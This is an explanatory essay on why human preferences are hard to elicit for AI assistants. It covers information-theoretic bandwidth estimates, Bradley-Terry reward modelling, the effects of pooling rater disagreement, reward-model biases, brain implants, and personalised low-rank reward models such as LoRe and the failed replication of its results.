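# Why human preferences are hard to elicit, and whether AI could model them without much input

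## What it takes to learn what one person wants

Preference elicitation is the problem of finding out what a person wants well enough to advise them or act for them. Researchers worked on it long before language models existed, for instance to build systems that recommend films or products. AI assistants have made the problem larger, because people now ask them for whole pieces of work, which involve many more decisions than the request mentions.

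The request "Plan a week in Portugal in May for the two of us, under €2,000" specifies the country, the month, the number of travellers and the budget. It leaves open whether the couple would rather see four towns or stay in one, whether they mind a 6 a.m. flight, how much they care about food, how much walking is too much, and whether they would save on hotels to pay for one extravagant dinner. The assistant has to settle all of these somehow, because an itinerary must say where the couple will stay and what they will do. Similarly, a person who asks for a wedding speech rarely says how funny it should be, or whether to mention the groom's first marriage.

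A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A person's taste is their preferences in areas such as art, food, style and leisure, where people may differ without anyone being wrong. Elicitation means getting a person to reveal their preferences by asking questions or offering choices.

Information theory measures what the assistant still has to find out in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose the Portugal trip depends on ten unrelated either-or choices, with both options equally likely as far as the assistant can tell. There are then 1,024 possible trips, and singling out the right one takes ten bits. In practice the assistant starts with a prior, which is a model's predictions about a person before that person has told it anything, and a good prior makes most answers less informative. The essayist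 gwern worked this out in irritation after making 5,445 ratings to teach the image generator Midjourney a personal style. A comparison with even odds yields one bit, but one with 95:5 odds yields less than 0.29, so ten questions at those odds yield less than three bits.

Evidence about what someone wants also includes what they say they want, what they choose from the options in front of them, and how satisfied they are after living with the result, and these can conflict. The couple may say they want somewhere quiet, pick the hotel with the best photographs, and come home dissatisfied on both counts. While rating images, gwern had to make an effort not to vote for the glossy, well-finished but unimaginative picture, and this became harder as the ratings piled up. A model fitted to careless votes could predict the next vote well and still be wrong about which pictures gwern wanted.

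### From choices to a score

Developers of language and image models rely heavily on choices. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an output, and then trains the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

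The step from choices to scores usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each output a number u, and the probability that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(u(B) − u(A)))

If one itinerary scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick the first itinerary 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training infers the scores from the raters' choices. For each comparison, the developer computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the first itinerary and 1.31 if the rater picked the second. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty.

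Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to say how good an itinerary is in absolute terms. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the choices as ground truth, as one would the answers in a mathematical dataset. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, and they may reward a confident reply that is wrong. Giving each output a single score also rules out some real patterns of preference. Someone may prefer the cheap trip to the short one, the short one to the scenic one, and the scenic one to the cheap one, and no three scores can represent all of those preferences at once.

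### What pooling loses

The reward model takes the prompt and the output as inputs. The inputs usually don't include who made the choice, so the developer in effect fits one set of scores to everybody.

If half the raters always prefer a walking holiday and half always prefer a beach, each option wins 50% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting reward model scores them equally even though every rater has a firm preference. If 70% always prefer walking, the best fit scores walking higher by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and an assistant trained to get the highest score will propose walking to anyone who has not said otherwise. The same 0.85 would result if every rater leaned mildly towards walking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of rater who made them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more outputs.

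With more than two options, the pooled score may not follow the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters differ in ways the model has no data on, the Bradley-Terry method ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the alternatives. Say 60% of raters rank walking first, then the beach, then a city, and the other 40% rank the beach first, then a city, then walking. The beach ranks first because it wins an average of 70% of its comparisons and walking wins 60%, even though most raters prefer walking.

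| Option | Against walking | Against beach | Against city | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Beach | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| City | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Walking beats every other option head to head, yet the beach gets the top score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the failures that reward models inherit from the Borda rule. The beach is arguably a decent compromise, but it is an odd result for an assistant that serves one couple at a time and doesn't need to compromise between them and strangers.

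A tally of choices also doesn't record how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college, trained on feedback from mostly well-off customers. Those customers prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

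Developers can undo pooling by giving the reward model some data about the rater. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a new user's ratings of images from 15 they have already rated. This looks harder for text. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to judge personalised replies reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and trained raters agreed only moderately with each other about which replies were good. Such datasets seldom include ratings from the person the reply is for, who is the obvious judge of it.

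### How often raters disagree

Pooling matters because people often disagree about which reply is better. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, counting "tie" as a verdict. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, so part of what a reward model learns depends on whom the developer hired.

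In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a stricter definition of disagreement that excludes ties and cases where everyone's preference was slight. They still found disagreement on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. They then sorted the causes in samples of the disputed pairs, allowing several per pair. Reply length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth of each, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%. Outright errors in the replies played a part in 14% and 24%. This suggests that most of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things rather than from errors.

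That is probably a little generous to the raters, who are not consistent with themselves either. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median rater in PRISM, another preference dataset, gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they had scored. Some of those gaps may be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical. Still, some of the apparent difference between two people is likely to come from each person's own inconsistency.

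The arithmetic above suggests that a reward model should at least be undecided where raters split, but in practice it often is not. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one reply about as decisively on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even when the training data included every individual vote. This may be partly because, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports, reward models tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting when pairs with opposite preferences were mixed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 judgements per item on replies to open-ended requests and found that reward models tracked the average human rating least well on the items that divided people most, which are the items where taste matters.

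### The pull towards the commonest taste

Krea, a company that builds image models, gives the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawing. Tuning a model for either would be easy, but according to the passage reproduced in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), merging their ratings produces a model too weakly biased "to make either party happy".

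A reward model takes the prompt as an input, so a user's explicit request ought to override the average preference. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether it does. They took 300 ordinary image captions and rewrote each to ask for qualities that rating guidelines mark down, such as poor lighting or a gloomy mood. They generated an image from each version and checked which one the reward models scored higher for the rewritten caption. HPSv3, a widely used reward model, scored the image that fitted the request higher only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. BLIP, a model that matches images to text and has no preference training, picked the right image 96.5% of the time. This suggests that the request was clear enough for a model to match to the right image, and that preference training is the most likely cause of HPSv3's errors. HPSv3's developers had trained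 it only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%, which filters unusual tastes out of the training data. Guo and colleagues object that such models serve "an imaginary, abstract person" instead of the actual user.

Raters' choices can also reflect preferences that nobody asked about. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked faces after being told that all the images were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions mentioned only image fidelity. The reward models also favored attractive faces. Of 40 facial attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five preference models, and image generators tuned on such scores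 sometimes ignored a prompt for an unattractive face.

The case against pooled ratings is weaker for text. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the responses fell into two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They leave the cause of this similarity open, and shared training data could explain it as well as shared ratings could.

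*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compared language models' replies with the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries. Participants saw everyday prompts, including requests for travel advice and writing help, and chose among replies reflecting different values. The English replies of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences. The study also found a problem with how preferences are collected, because raters can choose only among the replies they are shown. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised that to 60%, so at least this part of the problem has a simple remedy.

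### Why this matters for alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. The easiest part to check is whether a system followed its instructions. The Portugal itinerary can meet all four stated conditions and still be a week that neither traveller would have chosen, because the assistant filled the gaps with the preferences of an average rater. This does little harm while a person reads every draft and can reject it, but it does more when the assistant books the flights itself or makes a hundred such decisions a day that nobody reviews.

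The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who hand a task to a fast machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Guardian Angels* (2025), an essay by gwern, quotes this warning and criticizes RLHF for succeeding "by not learning any actual human's preference".

There are four main views of what it would take to learn a person's preferences better. The first is that people cannot tell an AI enough about what they care about, because their bandwidth (the bits per second they can take in or give out) is too low. The second is that a well-trained model needs very little input from a person, because its prior already covers most of what that person will want. The third is that many preferences do not exist until someone asks about them, so the way of asking partly determines the answer. The fourth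 is that a person's taste is theirs to form, and even a perfect prediction of it would not form it for them.

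## The view that people cannot tell an AI enough

Elon Musk expressed this view in 2018 when explaining the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company: "we have a bandwidth problem. You just can't communicate through your fingers." Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote the remark to disagree with it. On Musk's side of the argument, people know what they want in far more detail than they can communicate, so even an excellent assistant has to guess at most of it. Whether that is right depends on how fast people can express themselves, how much an assistant needs to hear, and how much of what people say reaches it.

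### How fast people express themselves

The best-known estimate of how fast speech conveys information comes from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 people reading versions of the same 15 short texts aloud, each in their native language, across 17 languages. For each recording, they divided the number of syllables by the reading time, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. They then used written corpora to estimate how many bits a syllable carries, given the syllable before it in the same word. This ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. Speakers of languages with less informative syllables talk faster, so multiplying the two numbers gave rates that clustered around 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

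The figure of 39 bits per second overstates how fast someone can explain what they want. The speakers had rehearsed the texts and did not have to work out what to say. The estimate also takes into account only the previous syllable, whereas a listener who has followed the whole sentence can predict much more of what comes next. Zheng and Meister use an older estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English carries only about one bit per letter once a reader uses everything that came before. At five letters a word, a presenter speaking 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits per second, and an advanced typist at 120 words a minute conveys 10.

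Zheng and Meister claim more broadly that nearly everything people do runs at about this speed. They count only differences that matter to the task, such as which key someone hits but not how hard. Meister described the measure to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, as how many binary decisions a person can make in a second. A champion who solves Rubik's cubes blindfolded takes in the starting position, which holds 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled deck, 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits per second. People who press the key matching whichever lamp lights up manage about 5 bits per second. The rates for reading and recognising objects are higher, at roughly 30 to 50. Zheng and Meister consider many of these estimates accurate only to within a factor of two.

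These figures count against Musk's explanation, though not against his complaint. Blindfolded cubers spend about as long studying the cube before putting on the blindfold as they do turning it, which is hard to explain if their hands are the limit. The senses take in around a billion bits per second, so the limit seems to be in the brain. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024), in the *New York Times*, that counting the unconscious control of the body would give a far higher rate, but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which include telling an assistant what one wants.

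Still, 10 bits per second is 36,000 bits an hour, and the Portugal trip needed only 10 bits, so speed alone is a weak argument that people cannot tell an AI enough. The argument is considerably stronger when it includes how systems usually collect preferences.

### What one answer is worth

Someone who needs five seconds to choose between two pictures conveys at most 0.2 bits per second, a fiftieth of the typist's rate. Comparing text takes much longer. At 250 words a minute, two 400-word itineraries take more than three minutes to read, and the reader's choice then conveys one bit. The reader will also have forgotten much of the first itinerary by the end of the second. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people retain about 0.4 bits per word of what they read, a figure gwern cites in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*

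People also give wrong answers, because they misread the question or click without thinking. If an answer is wrong with probability p, and the assistant thought both answers equally likely beforehand, the answer carries

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after the answer. If one answer in five is wrong, p = 0.2 and H(p) is 0.46 + 0.26 = 0.72 bits, so the answer provides about 0.28 bits of information. The value is this low because the assistant cannot tell which answers are wrong. At p = 0.5, the answers are random and carry no information. If one answer was more likely than the other beforehand, the value is lower still, so 1 − H(p) is a maximum.

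Suppose the assistant has to learn how someone ranks 20 restaurants. There are 20! possible orders, about 2.4 billion billion, so specifying one takes log₂(20!), or about 61 bits. Dividing 61 by the number of bits one answer provides gives the smallest number of answers that could determine the ranking.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed, at least | Time at 5 seconds each |
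|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | about 61 | 5 minutes |
| 10% | 0.53 | about 115 | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 0.28 | about 220 | 18 minutes |
| 30% | 0.12 | about 515 | 43 minutes |
| 40% | 0.03 | about 2,100 | 3 hours |

Twenty restaurants make only 190 pairs. At a 20% error rate, asking about every pair once would yield at most 53 bits, so the assistant would have to repeat some questions. Repeated questions are less informative, because a person who remembers the earlier answer will probably give it again, right or wrong. The table is also optimistic because it is calculated as if both answers to every question were equally likely, which takes a good method of choosing questions, and as if people erred equally often on all pairs. They presumably err most on restaurants they like about equally.

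On the other hand, someone who already had the ranking in their head could read out the 20 names in half a minute. The exercise is slow because hardly anyone has such a list ready, and because each click gives so little information.

### How the options multiply

Preferences about holidays are harder to convey than preferences about a list of restaurants because a holiday combines many features. With ten features and four options for each, such as four regions or four grades of hotel, there are 4¹⁰ possible trips, or just over a million. Identifying the best one takes 20 bits, or at least 72 answers if each has a 20% chance of being wrong. A full ranking contains about 19.5 million bits. Typing it at 10 bits per second would take more than three weeks without a break, and conveying it through five-second choices with the same error rate would take 11 years.

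The assistant doesn't need a person's full ranking of trips, but it needs more than their favourite, because the favourite is often sold out or over budget and it then has to choose among whatever remains. How much more it needs depends on how the features combine. If each contributes separately, so that a better hotel is worth the same in any town, 40 scores (four for each feature) cover all the million trips. But the value of one feature often depends on another. A long walk that is pleasant in a cool place is miserable in a hot one, for example. Scoring every combination of two features takes 720 numbers (45 pairs of features, with 16 combinations in each), and scoring every combination of three takes 7,680. The strength of the bandwidth argument therefore depends heavily on how much the features affect each other's value to a person, as well as on how fast people speak.

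The most ambitious version of the argument is that people can say only a tiny fraction of what is in their heads. Gwern cites an estimate that storing a human brain, down to individual neurons and their connections, would take 8,000 terabytes. Someone who typed 100 words a minute for their entire waking life would produce about 2.8 billion words, or 22 gigabytes of text, which is less than a three-hundred-thousandth of that. But storage capacity is a poor measure of how much a person has to tell. Zheng and Meister point out that people learn through the same slow channel. At 10 bits per second, day and night for a hundred years, a person would take in less than 4 gigabytes. If they are right, most of the 8,000 terabytes cannot record anything the person has learned, let alone what they like.

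### Limits that faster answers would not remove

Most people wouldn't put up with eighteen minutes of questions about 20 restaurants. Those who did would get careless, as gwern found while rating images for Midjourney. If the share of wrong answers rises from 20% to 30%, the number of questions needed more than doubles. A long questionnaire can therefore produce answers that carry very little information, and adding questions makes the problem worse.

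People also withhold information that they could easily state. A traveller may not want to tell an assistant how much money is really available, or that the trip is an attempt to save the marriage, especially if their partner reads the same conversation. Such facts may help the assistant plan the trip more than any number of hotel comparisons.

People also act on preferences they cannot put into words. The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked shoppers to judge which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people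 often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and offer a plausible theory instead. If an AI assistant asks someone what they look for in a hotel, they may sincerely offer a theory of this kind, which would be of little use for predicting which hotel they will like.

The stockings were all the same, though, so the experiment shows that people can be wrong about why they chose, not that they have rich preferences they can't describe. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk wants more bandwidth between people and machines* (2023) has a better illustration of the latter. The victim of a mugging may picture the attacker's face clearly and still need a long time to describe it to a sketch artist. Visual taste is often like this. Many people can look at photographs and pick out the room they would like to live in at a glance, but would struggle to describe it to a decorator.

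### Menus, ballots and forms

In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, Bruce Schneier sets out an argument, developed with the AI researcher Tantum Collins, that much of what people could say never gets through because they have no way to say it. In information theory, a lossy channel drops part of the message. A diner may have detailed wishes and a kitchen may be able to make many dishes, but the only link between them is a menu with a few dozen items. Standard clothes sizes lose information about bodies in the same way, diplomas lose information about what job candidates can do, and ballots lose information about political views.

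Menus and ballots convey little of what people want. A diner choosing from 32 dishes conveys at most five bits of information, and a voter choosing between two candidates conveys one bit every few years. Either is less than a person could say in a second. Institutions use these formats because a chef cannot have a long conversation with every table and a legislature cannot have one with every citizen. Schneier and Collins expect AI to make such conversations practical. A system would match a detailed description of what each person wants with an equally detailed description of what suppliers can provide. Music recommendation has already moved partway toward this. Radio offered a handful of stations, early online services recommended more jazz to people who liked jazz, and streaming services now combine each listener's history with many features of each track. The most extreme version is a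 device that uses a model of its owner's political views to vote on the owner's behalf, on issues large and small.

This diagnosis seems right, and it places the bottleneck somewhere other than where Musk does. If a form accepts only five bits, a faster connection to the brain won't help, but letting the person talk will. The proposed cure is weaker in places. One reader commented on the essay that short menus also simplify kitchen work and staff training, so a chef who learned everything about a diner might still be unable to use most of it. Another objected to the suggestion that employers could assess candidates from their coursework and teachers' feedback, because people need to be able to leave their past behind. A vague diploma protects candidates who want to do that. Schneier also raises the privacy problem, adds that democracy needs people to deliberate as well as have their wishes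 counted, and describes the political version as "still science fiction".

### How much a sentence carries

Even without new technology, people can convey far more by talking than by clicking. At one bit per letter, a 40-letter sentence carries about 40 bits, while a click carries at most one. The practical difference is even larger. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that a short sentence can convey so much because the speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, and the words only have to point to the relevant part.

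A traveler might tell a trip planner, "My husband had a knee replacement in March." A planner who knows about knees and about Lisbon can draw conclusions about hills, lifts, cobbled streets, walking tours and aisle seats, though the sentence mentions none of them. The sentence carries only about 40 bits, but it settles dozens of decisions because the planner's own knowledge connects them. If the traveler instead chooses one hotel over another, the planner learns which of the two they prefer, but not whether the reason was the lift, the price or the photograph.

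This is a strong reply to the bandwidth argument, and it works best for people whose wishes follow the usual pattern. If the husband is determined to climb every tower in Portugal, the planner's inferences are wrong and correcting them takes more sentences. Words can also mislead when both sides wrongly think they share a meaning. A traveller who asks for somewhere "quiet" may mean no traffic or no other tourists. Even when a request is clear, a model may disregard it, as HPSv3 often did with captions that asked for gloomy images. The second view concerns how much further shared knowledge can reduce the need to ask.

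### Whether brain implants would widen the channel

Musk proposes to bypass typing and speech with a brain-computer interface (BCI), which records the activity of neurons and translates it into text or commands. At present, BCIs are mostly for people with paralysis. On 30 October 2026, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), Musk predicted that their output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years".

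Neuralink has reached 75 words a minute in decoding attempted speech, which is about 6 bits per second by the one-bit-per-letter rule. Its record for moving a cursor is higher, at 11.32 bits per second, up from a previous best of 10.39, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10, according to Neuralink's own figures, collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another group's system, which let one participant type 110 characters a minute, or a little under 2 bits per second, with 1.6% of words wrong. Chip.pl cautions against ranking laboratories by such numbers, since the laboratories use different tasks and counting methods.

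These gains are enormous for someone who can't move or speak, but for everyone else they are about what Zheng and Meister would expect. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work as well. The current results don't quite confirm this prediction, because these implants mostly decode attempted movements of the hands or mouth and may be limited by those movements. Jiang leaves open the possibility that an inner stream of plans and meanings runs faster, but nobody has measured its speed.

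Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a much higher rate, more than 200 bits per second, for the company's implant. The company played sequences of tones to sheep and used recordings from their auditory cortex to identify the tones. This is a good test of how much the device can read, but it does not show how fast a person could express a choice, because the sheep were not choosing anything.

Paradromics also disputes the figure of 10 bits per second. It calculates that describing a person's posture would take 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each and ten readings a second. This is an overestimate, because it treats every posture as equally likely and unrelated to the one before. It also counts movements that Zheng and Meister leave out on purpose because they make no difference to the task, just as a person's posture would make little difference to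 an AI booking their hotel.

The company's chief executive, Matt Angle, is more accommodating in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepting that behaviour runs at between 10 and 50 bits per second and defending richer implants on other grounds. Zheng and Meister had suggested that a paralysed person with a robot that anticipates their wishes could get by on a few words, such as "Siri: sip beer". Angle replies that not everyone wants a beer poured into their mouth. He imagines a fairground game in which players throw a basketball into the left hoop when they see a cat and the right hoop when they see a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, and a robot could do the throwing, but then there would be no point in playing. This is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost the use of their bodies, but it doesn't support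 the claim that implants would let people tell an AI more of what they want.

A more promising argument for implants is that electrodes might pick up information that is "not ... consciously accessible", as Angle told MIT Technology Review. An implant that did this might recover the picture that the mugging victim can't describe, or the real reason a shopper chose the rightmost stockings. That would address the problem Nisbett and Wilson identified, which faster typing would not.

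Jiang objects that software can decode much from a person's brain that they have not decided to say. A decoded word may be only one of several candidates active in the language system, and a classifier may identify a preference before the person is willing to state it. The decoded signal counts as the person's own expression only if they confirm it, which they can do only at the usual human speed. An assistant could skip confirmation and act on the raw signal, but it would then be inferring what the person wants from brain activity, much as it might from their browsing history. It could, for example, book an expensive hotel because the person was briefly interested in the pool.

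## The view that a well-trained model needs to ask very little

According to the second view, a language model's general knowledge of people's preferences can replace most of the answers a person would otherwise have to give, so it matters much less that people give them slowly. People who know each other well can often order for one another in a restaurant, partly because they remember what the other person has eaten and partly because they know, for example, that someone who hates olives may well hate capers. A language model has no record of a new user's past choices, but it has learned plenty of the second kind of knowledge from what an enormous number of people have written about their likes and dislikes.

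### Counting only what is still unknown

Ranking 20 restaurants took 61 bits because the assistant had no idea which of the possible orders was right. An assistant that knows something about the person only has to find out the rest. Information theorists call the rest the conditional entropy and write it H(taste | what is known). The number of answers the assistant needs, N, then satisfies

N ≥ H(taste | what is known) / (bits per answer)

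Suppose the assistant has data showing that the person is a vegetarian with two small children, and was trained on thousands of reviews by similar people. If this leaves 15 of the 61 bits unknown, and one answer in five is still wrong, the assistant needs about 54 answers instead of 220. At five seconds each, they take four and a half minutes instead of eighteen. The saving requires no extra effort from the person because it comes from what other people have written.

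However, the prior has to be right about the particular person. Entropy is an average over everyone the assistant might meet. To identify one person's ranking, the assistant needs −log₂ of the probability it gave that ranking, in bits. It might need 10 bits for a typical vegetarian parent. For a vegetarian whose favourite restaurant is the steakhouse, because the chips are good and the owner is a friend, it might need 70, more than if it had known nothing. A stronger prior therefore helps most people but can make things worse for those with unusual tastes, whom pooled reward models already serve badly.

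The assistant also has to ask questions whose answers it cannot guess, or a few will not be enough. If it is already 95% sure which of two restaurants the person prefers, and one answer in five is wrong, asking gives it only about 0.06 bits of information. At that rate, collecting 15 bits would take about 270 answers, more than the ignorant assistant needed to collect all 61 bits.

### How few bits separate one person from another

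The case for a strong prior rests on the idea that people are much alike. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, Gwern argues that turning a model of an average human brain into a model of a specific person would take surprisingly little information. *Guardian Angels* puts the major differences in personality and moral values at "perhaps kilobits". Someone typing at 10 bits per second conveys a kilobit in under two minutes. Conveying it through five-second choices would take about 3,600 choices, or five hours, if one in five were wrong.

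Part of the evidence is that almost any two psychological measurements are at least slightly correlated, so the answer to one question gives some information about the answers to others. For example, men and women differ in how often they agree that Lincoln was a greater president than Washington. Genes are one reason for such patterns. According to a review of twin studies that Gwern cites, genetic differences account for about half of the variation in thousands of measured traits, and growing up in the same family accounts for another 17%.

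People also reveal a lot about themselves online. Gwern cites studies in which Facebook "likes" predicted personality about as well as people who knew the person did, and in which much of the information in someone's tweets could be recovered from the tweets of accounts they interacted with. Gwern also reports sometimes writing a long reply to an old post or email, then finding an earlier reply that was almost word for word the same.

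These findings look weaker once they are converted into bits. If two quantities jointly follow a bell curve, and one explains a share R² of the variation in the other, then knowing the first provides −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits of information about the second. Explaining half the variation therefore provides only half a bit. In one of the studies Gwern cites, a small sample of Facebook posts predicted 13% of the variation in measured IQ, which is about a tenth of a bit. A correlation of 0.1, which is typical between seemingly unrelated traits, provides less than a hundredth of a bit.

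The twin studies are even less useful to an assistant, because they measure where differences between people come from, not how easy those differences are to predict. To make predictions from genetics, an assistant would need the person's genome, and by Gwern's own figures common genetic variants explain only about 15% of the variation. Most of the studies also don't measure taste, and knowing that conscientiousness is partly heritable doesn't help much with choosing a hotel.

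Gwern replies that much of the variation behind the low percentages is random. If someone's answer to a question changes from one day to the next for no lasting reason, the change is not an important part of who they are, and a model of them need not reproduce it. That is reasonable for slips and passing moods. But a low percentage could equally result from the predictor missing a stable preference, and telling the two apart requires asking people the same question again.

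### How much a short questionnaire captures

Personality questionnaires offer a more direct test of how few questions can describe someone. Yarkoni (2010), in *The abbreviation of personality*, set out to replace eight well-known questionnaires, which between them contain 2,019 items and measure 203 traits, with a single short one. A computer program chose the items by trying many combinations and looking for the lowest cost, where

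cost = 0.03 × (number of items) + the sum over all traits of (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in the original score that the short version explains. An extra item is worth including only if it raises the R² values by more than 0.03 in total. Most of the reduction in items comes from counting the same item towards several traits.

The program cut the number of items by 91%, to 181. Yarkoni used half of a sample of 545 adults to choose the items and the other half to test them. The average correlation between the short and original scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.67, depending on the questionnaire. That is about as high as the correlation between people's scores when they take many of these questionnaires twice. The short version explained 13.9% of the variation in what people said they did, such as borrowing money or playing chess, compared with 14.8% for the originals.

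The compression is impressive, but both versions of the questionnaire left more than 85% of the variation in what people did unexplained. A short questionnaire can replace a long one and still describe a person poorly, because both measure the same broad traits. If those traits don't include someone's reason for playing chess, measuring them more efficiently won't reveal it.

Ten years later Yarkoni was one of 16 researchers who wrote *Descriptive, predictive and explanatory personality research* (Mõttus, Wood and colleagues, 2020), which stresses how much broad traits leave out and argues that good prediction needs many narrow ones. Its main example is an earlier study by Mõttus and another researcher, which predicted people's ages from a personality questionnaire. The study tested its predictions on people whose data it had not used to build the model.

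| Information used | Correlation with actual age | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Five broad traits | 0.28 | 8% |
| 30 narrower traits | 0.44 | 19% |
| 120 separate items | 0.54 | 29% |
| 300 separate items | 0.65 | 42% |

The items did better because averaging them into traits loses information. Older people were more likely to say that they take charge of situations, but less likely to say that they make others do things. Both items count towards assertiveness, so the two differences partly cancel in the score. The information was also spread across many items. When Mõttus and colleagues removed the half that predicted age best, the remaining 150 still reached 0.41.

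This is a serious problem for the idea that a model can infer most answers from a few others. If it could, going from 120 items to 300 would have added almost nothing. Age is not a preference, and the items did not ask about restaurants or holidays, so the results may differ for taste. They are compatible with Gwern's estimate of kilobits, since 300 answers on a five-point scale carry at most about 700 bits, but they count against the more hopeful idea that a dozen good questions would be enough.

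### Users as mixtures of shared tastes

If people differ in only a few ways, a reward model should be able to describe each user with a handful of numbers. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model on this principle. The name is short for low-rank reward modelling, and the idea comes from recommender systems. A film service has a table of users' ratings for each film, but most of the ratings are missing. It can fill in the gaps by assuming that the table has low rank, which means that every user's ratings are a mixture of a few basic patterns.

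LoRe does the same with scores for a language model's outputs. It learns several component reward models, R₁ to R_B, from many users at once, and gives each user a weight for every component. The score that user i gives an output y is

score = w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y) + … + w_B R_B(y)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The score then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual.

Suppose there are three components, which happen to correspond to rest, sightseeing and thrift. A week at the seaside scores 3, 1 and 2 on them, and a tour of four cities scores 1, 4 and 1. For a user with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the seaside totals 2.3 and the tour 1.9, so the model predicts a 60% chance of choosing the seaside. For a user with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the totals are 1.5 and 3.1, and the chance falls to 17%. Real components rarely have such clear meanings, because training only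 selects whatever combination best fits the choices.

For a new user, LoRe keeps the components fixed and learns only the weights. In the version Bose and colleagues tested, each output was represented by 4,096 numbers, so a separate reward model for one person would require learning 4,096 weights. LoRe might need only a few choices. On PRISM, where new users supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71% of their other choices, compared with 61% for a single pooled model.

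That would be strong evidence for the second view, but in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), Eldagla, Rane and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracy. They say LoRe's developers told them that a data-preparation bug had affected the figures. They then tested a corrected version on 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between replies collected in five countries. LoRe predicted about 61% of choices correctly, while the off-the-shelf reward model it started from predicted 64%. LoRe had largely memorised its training examples, getting 99.5% of those right.

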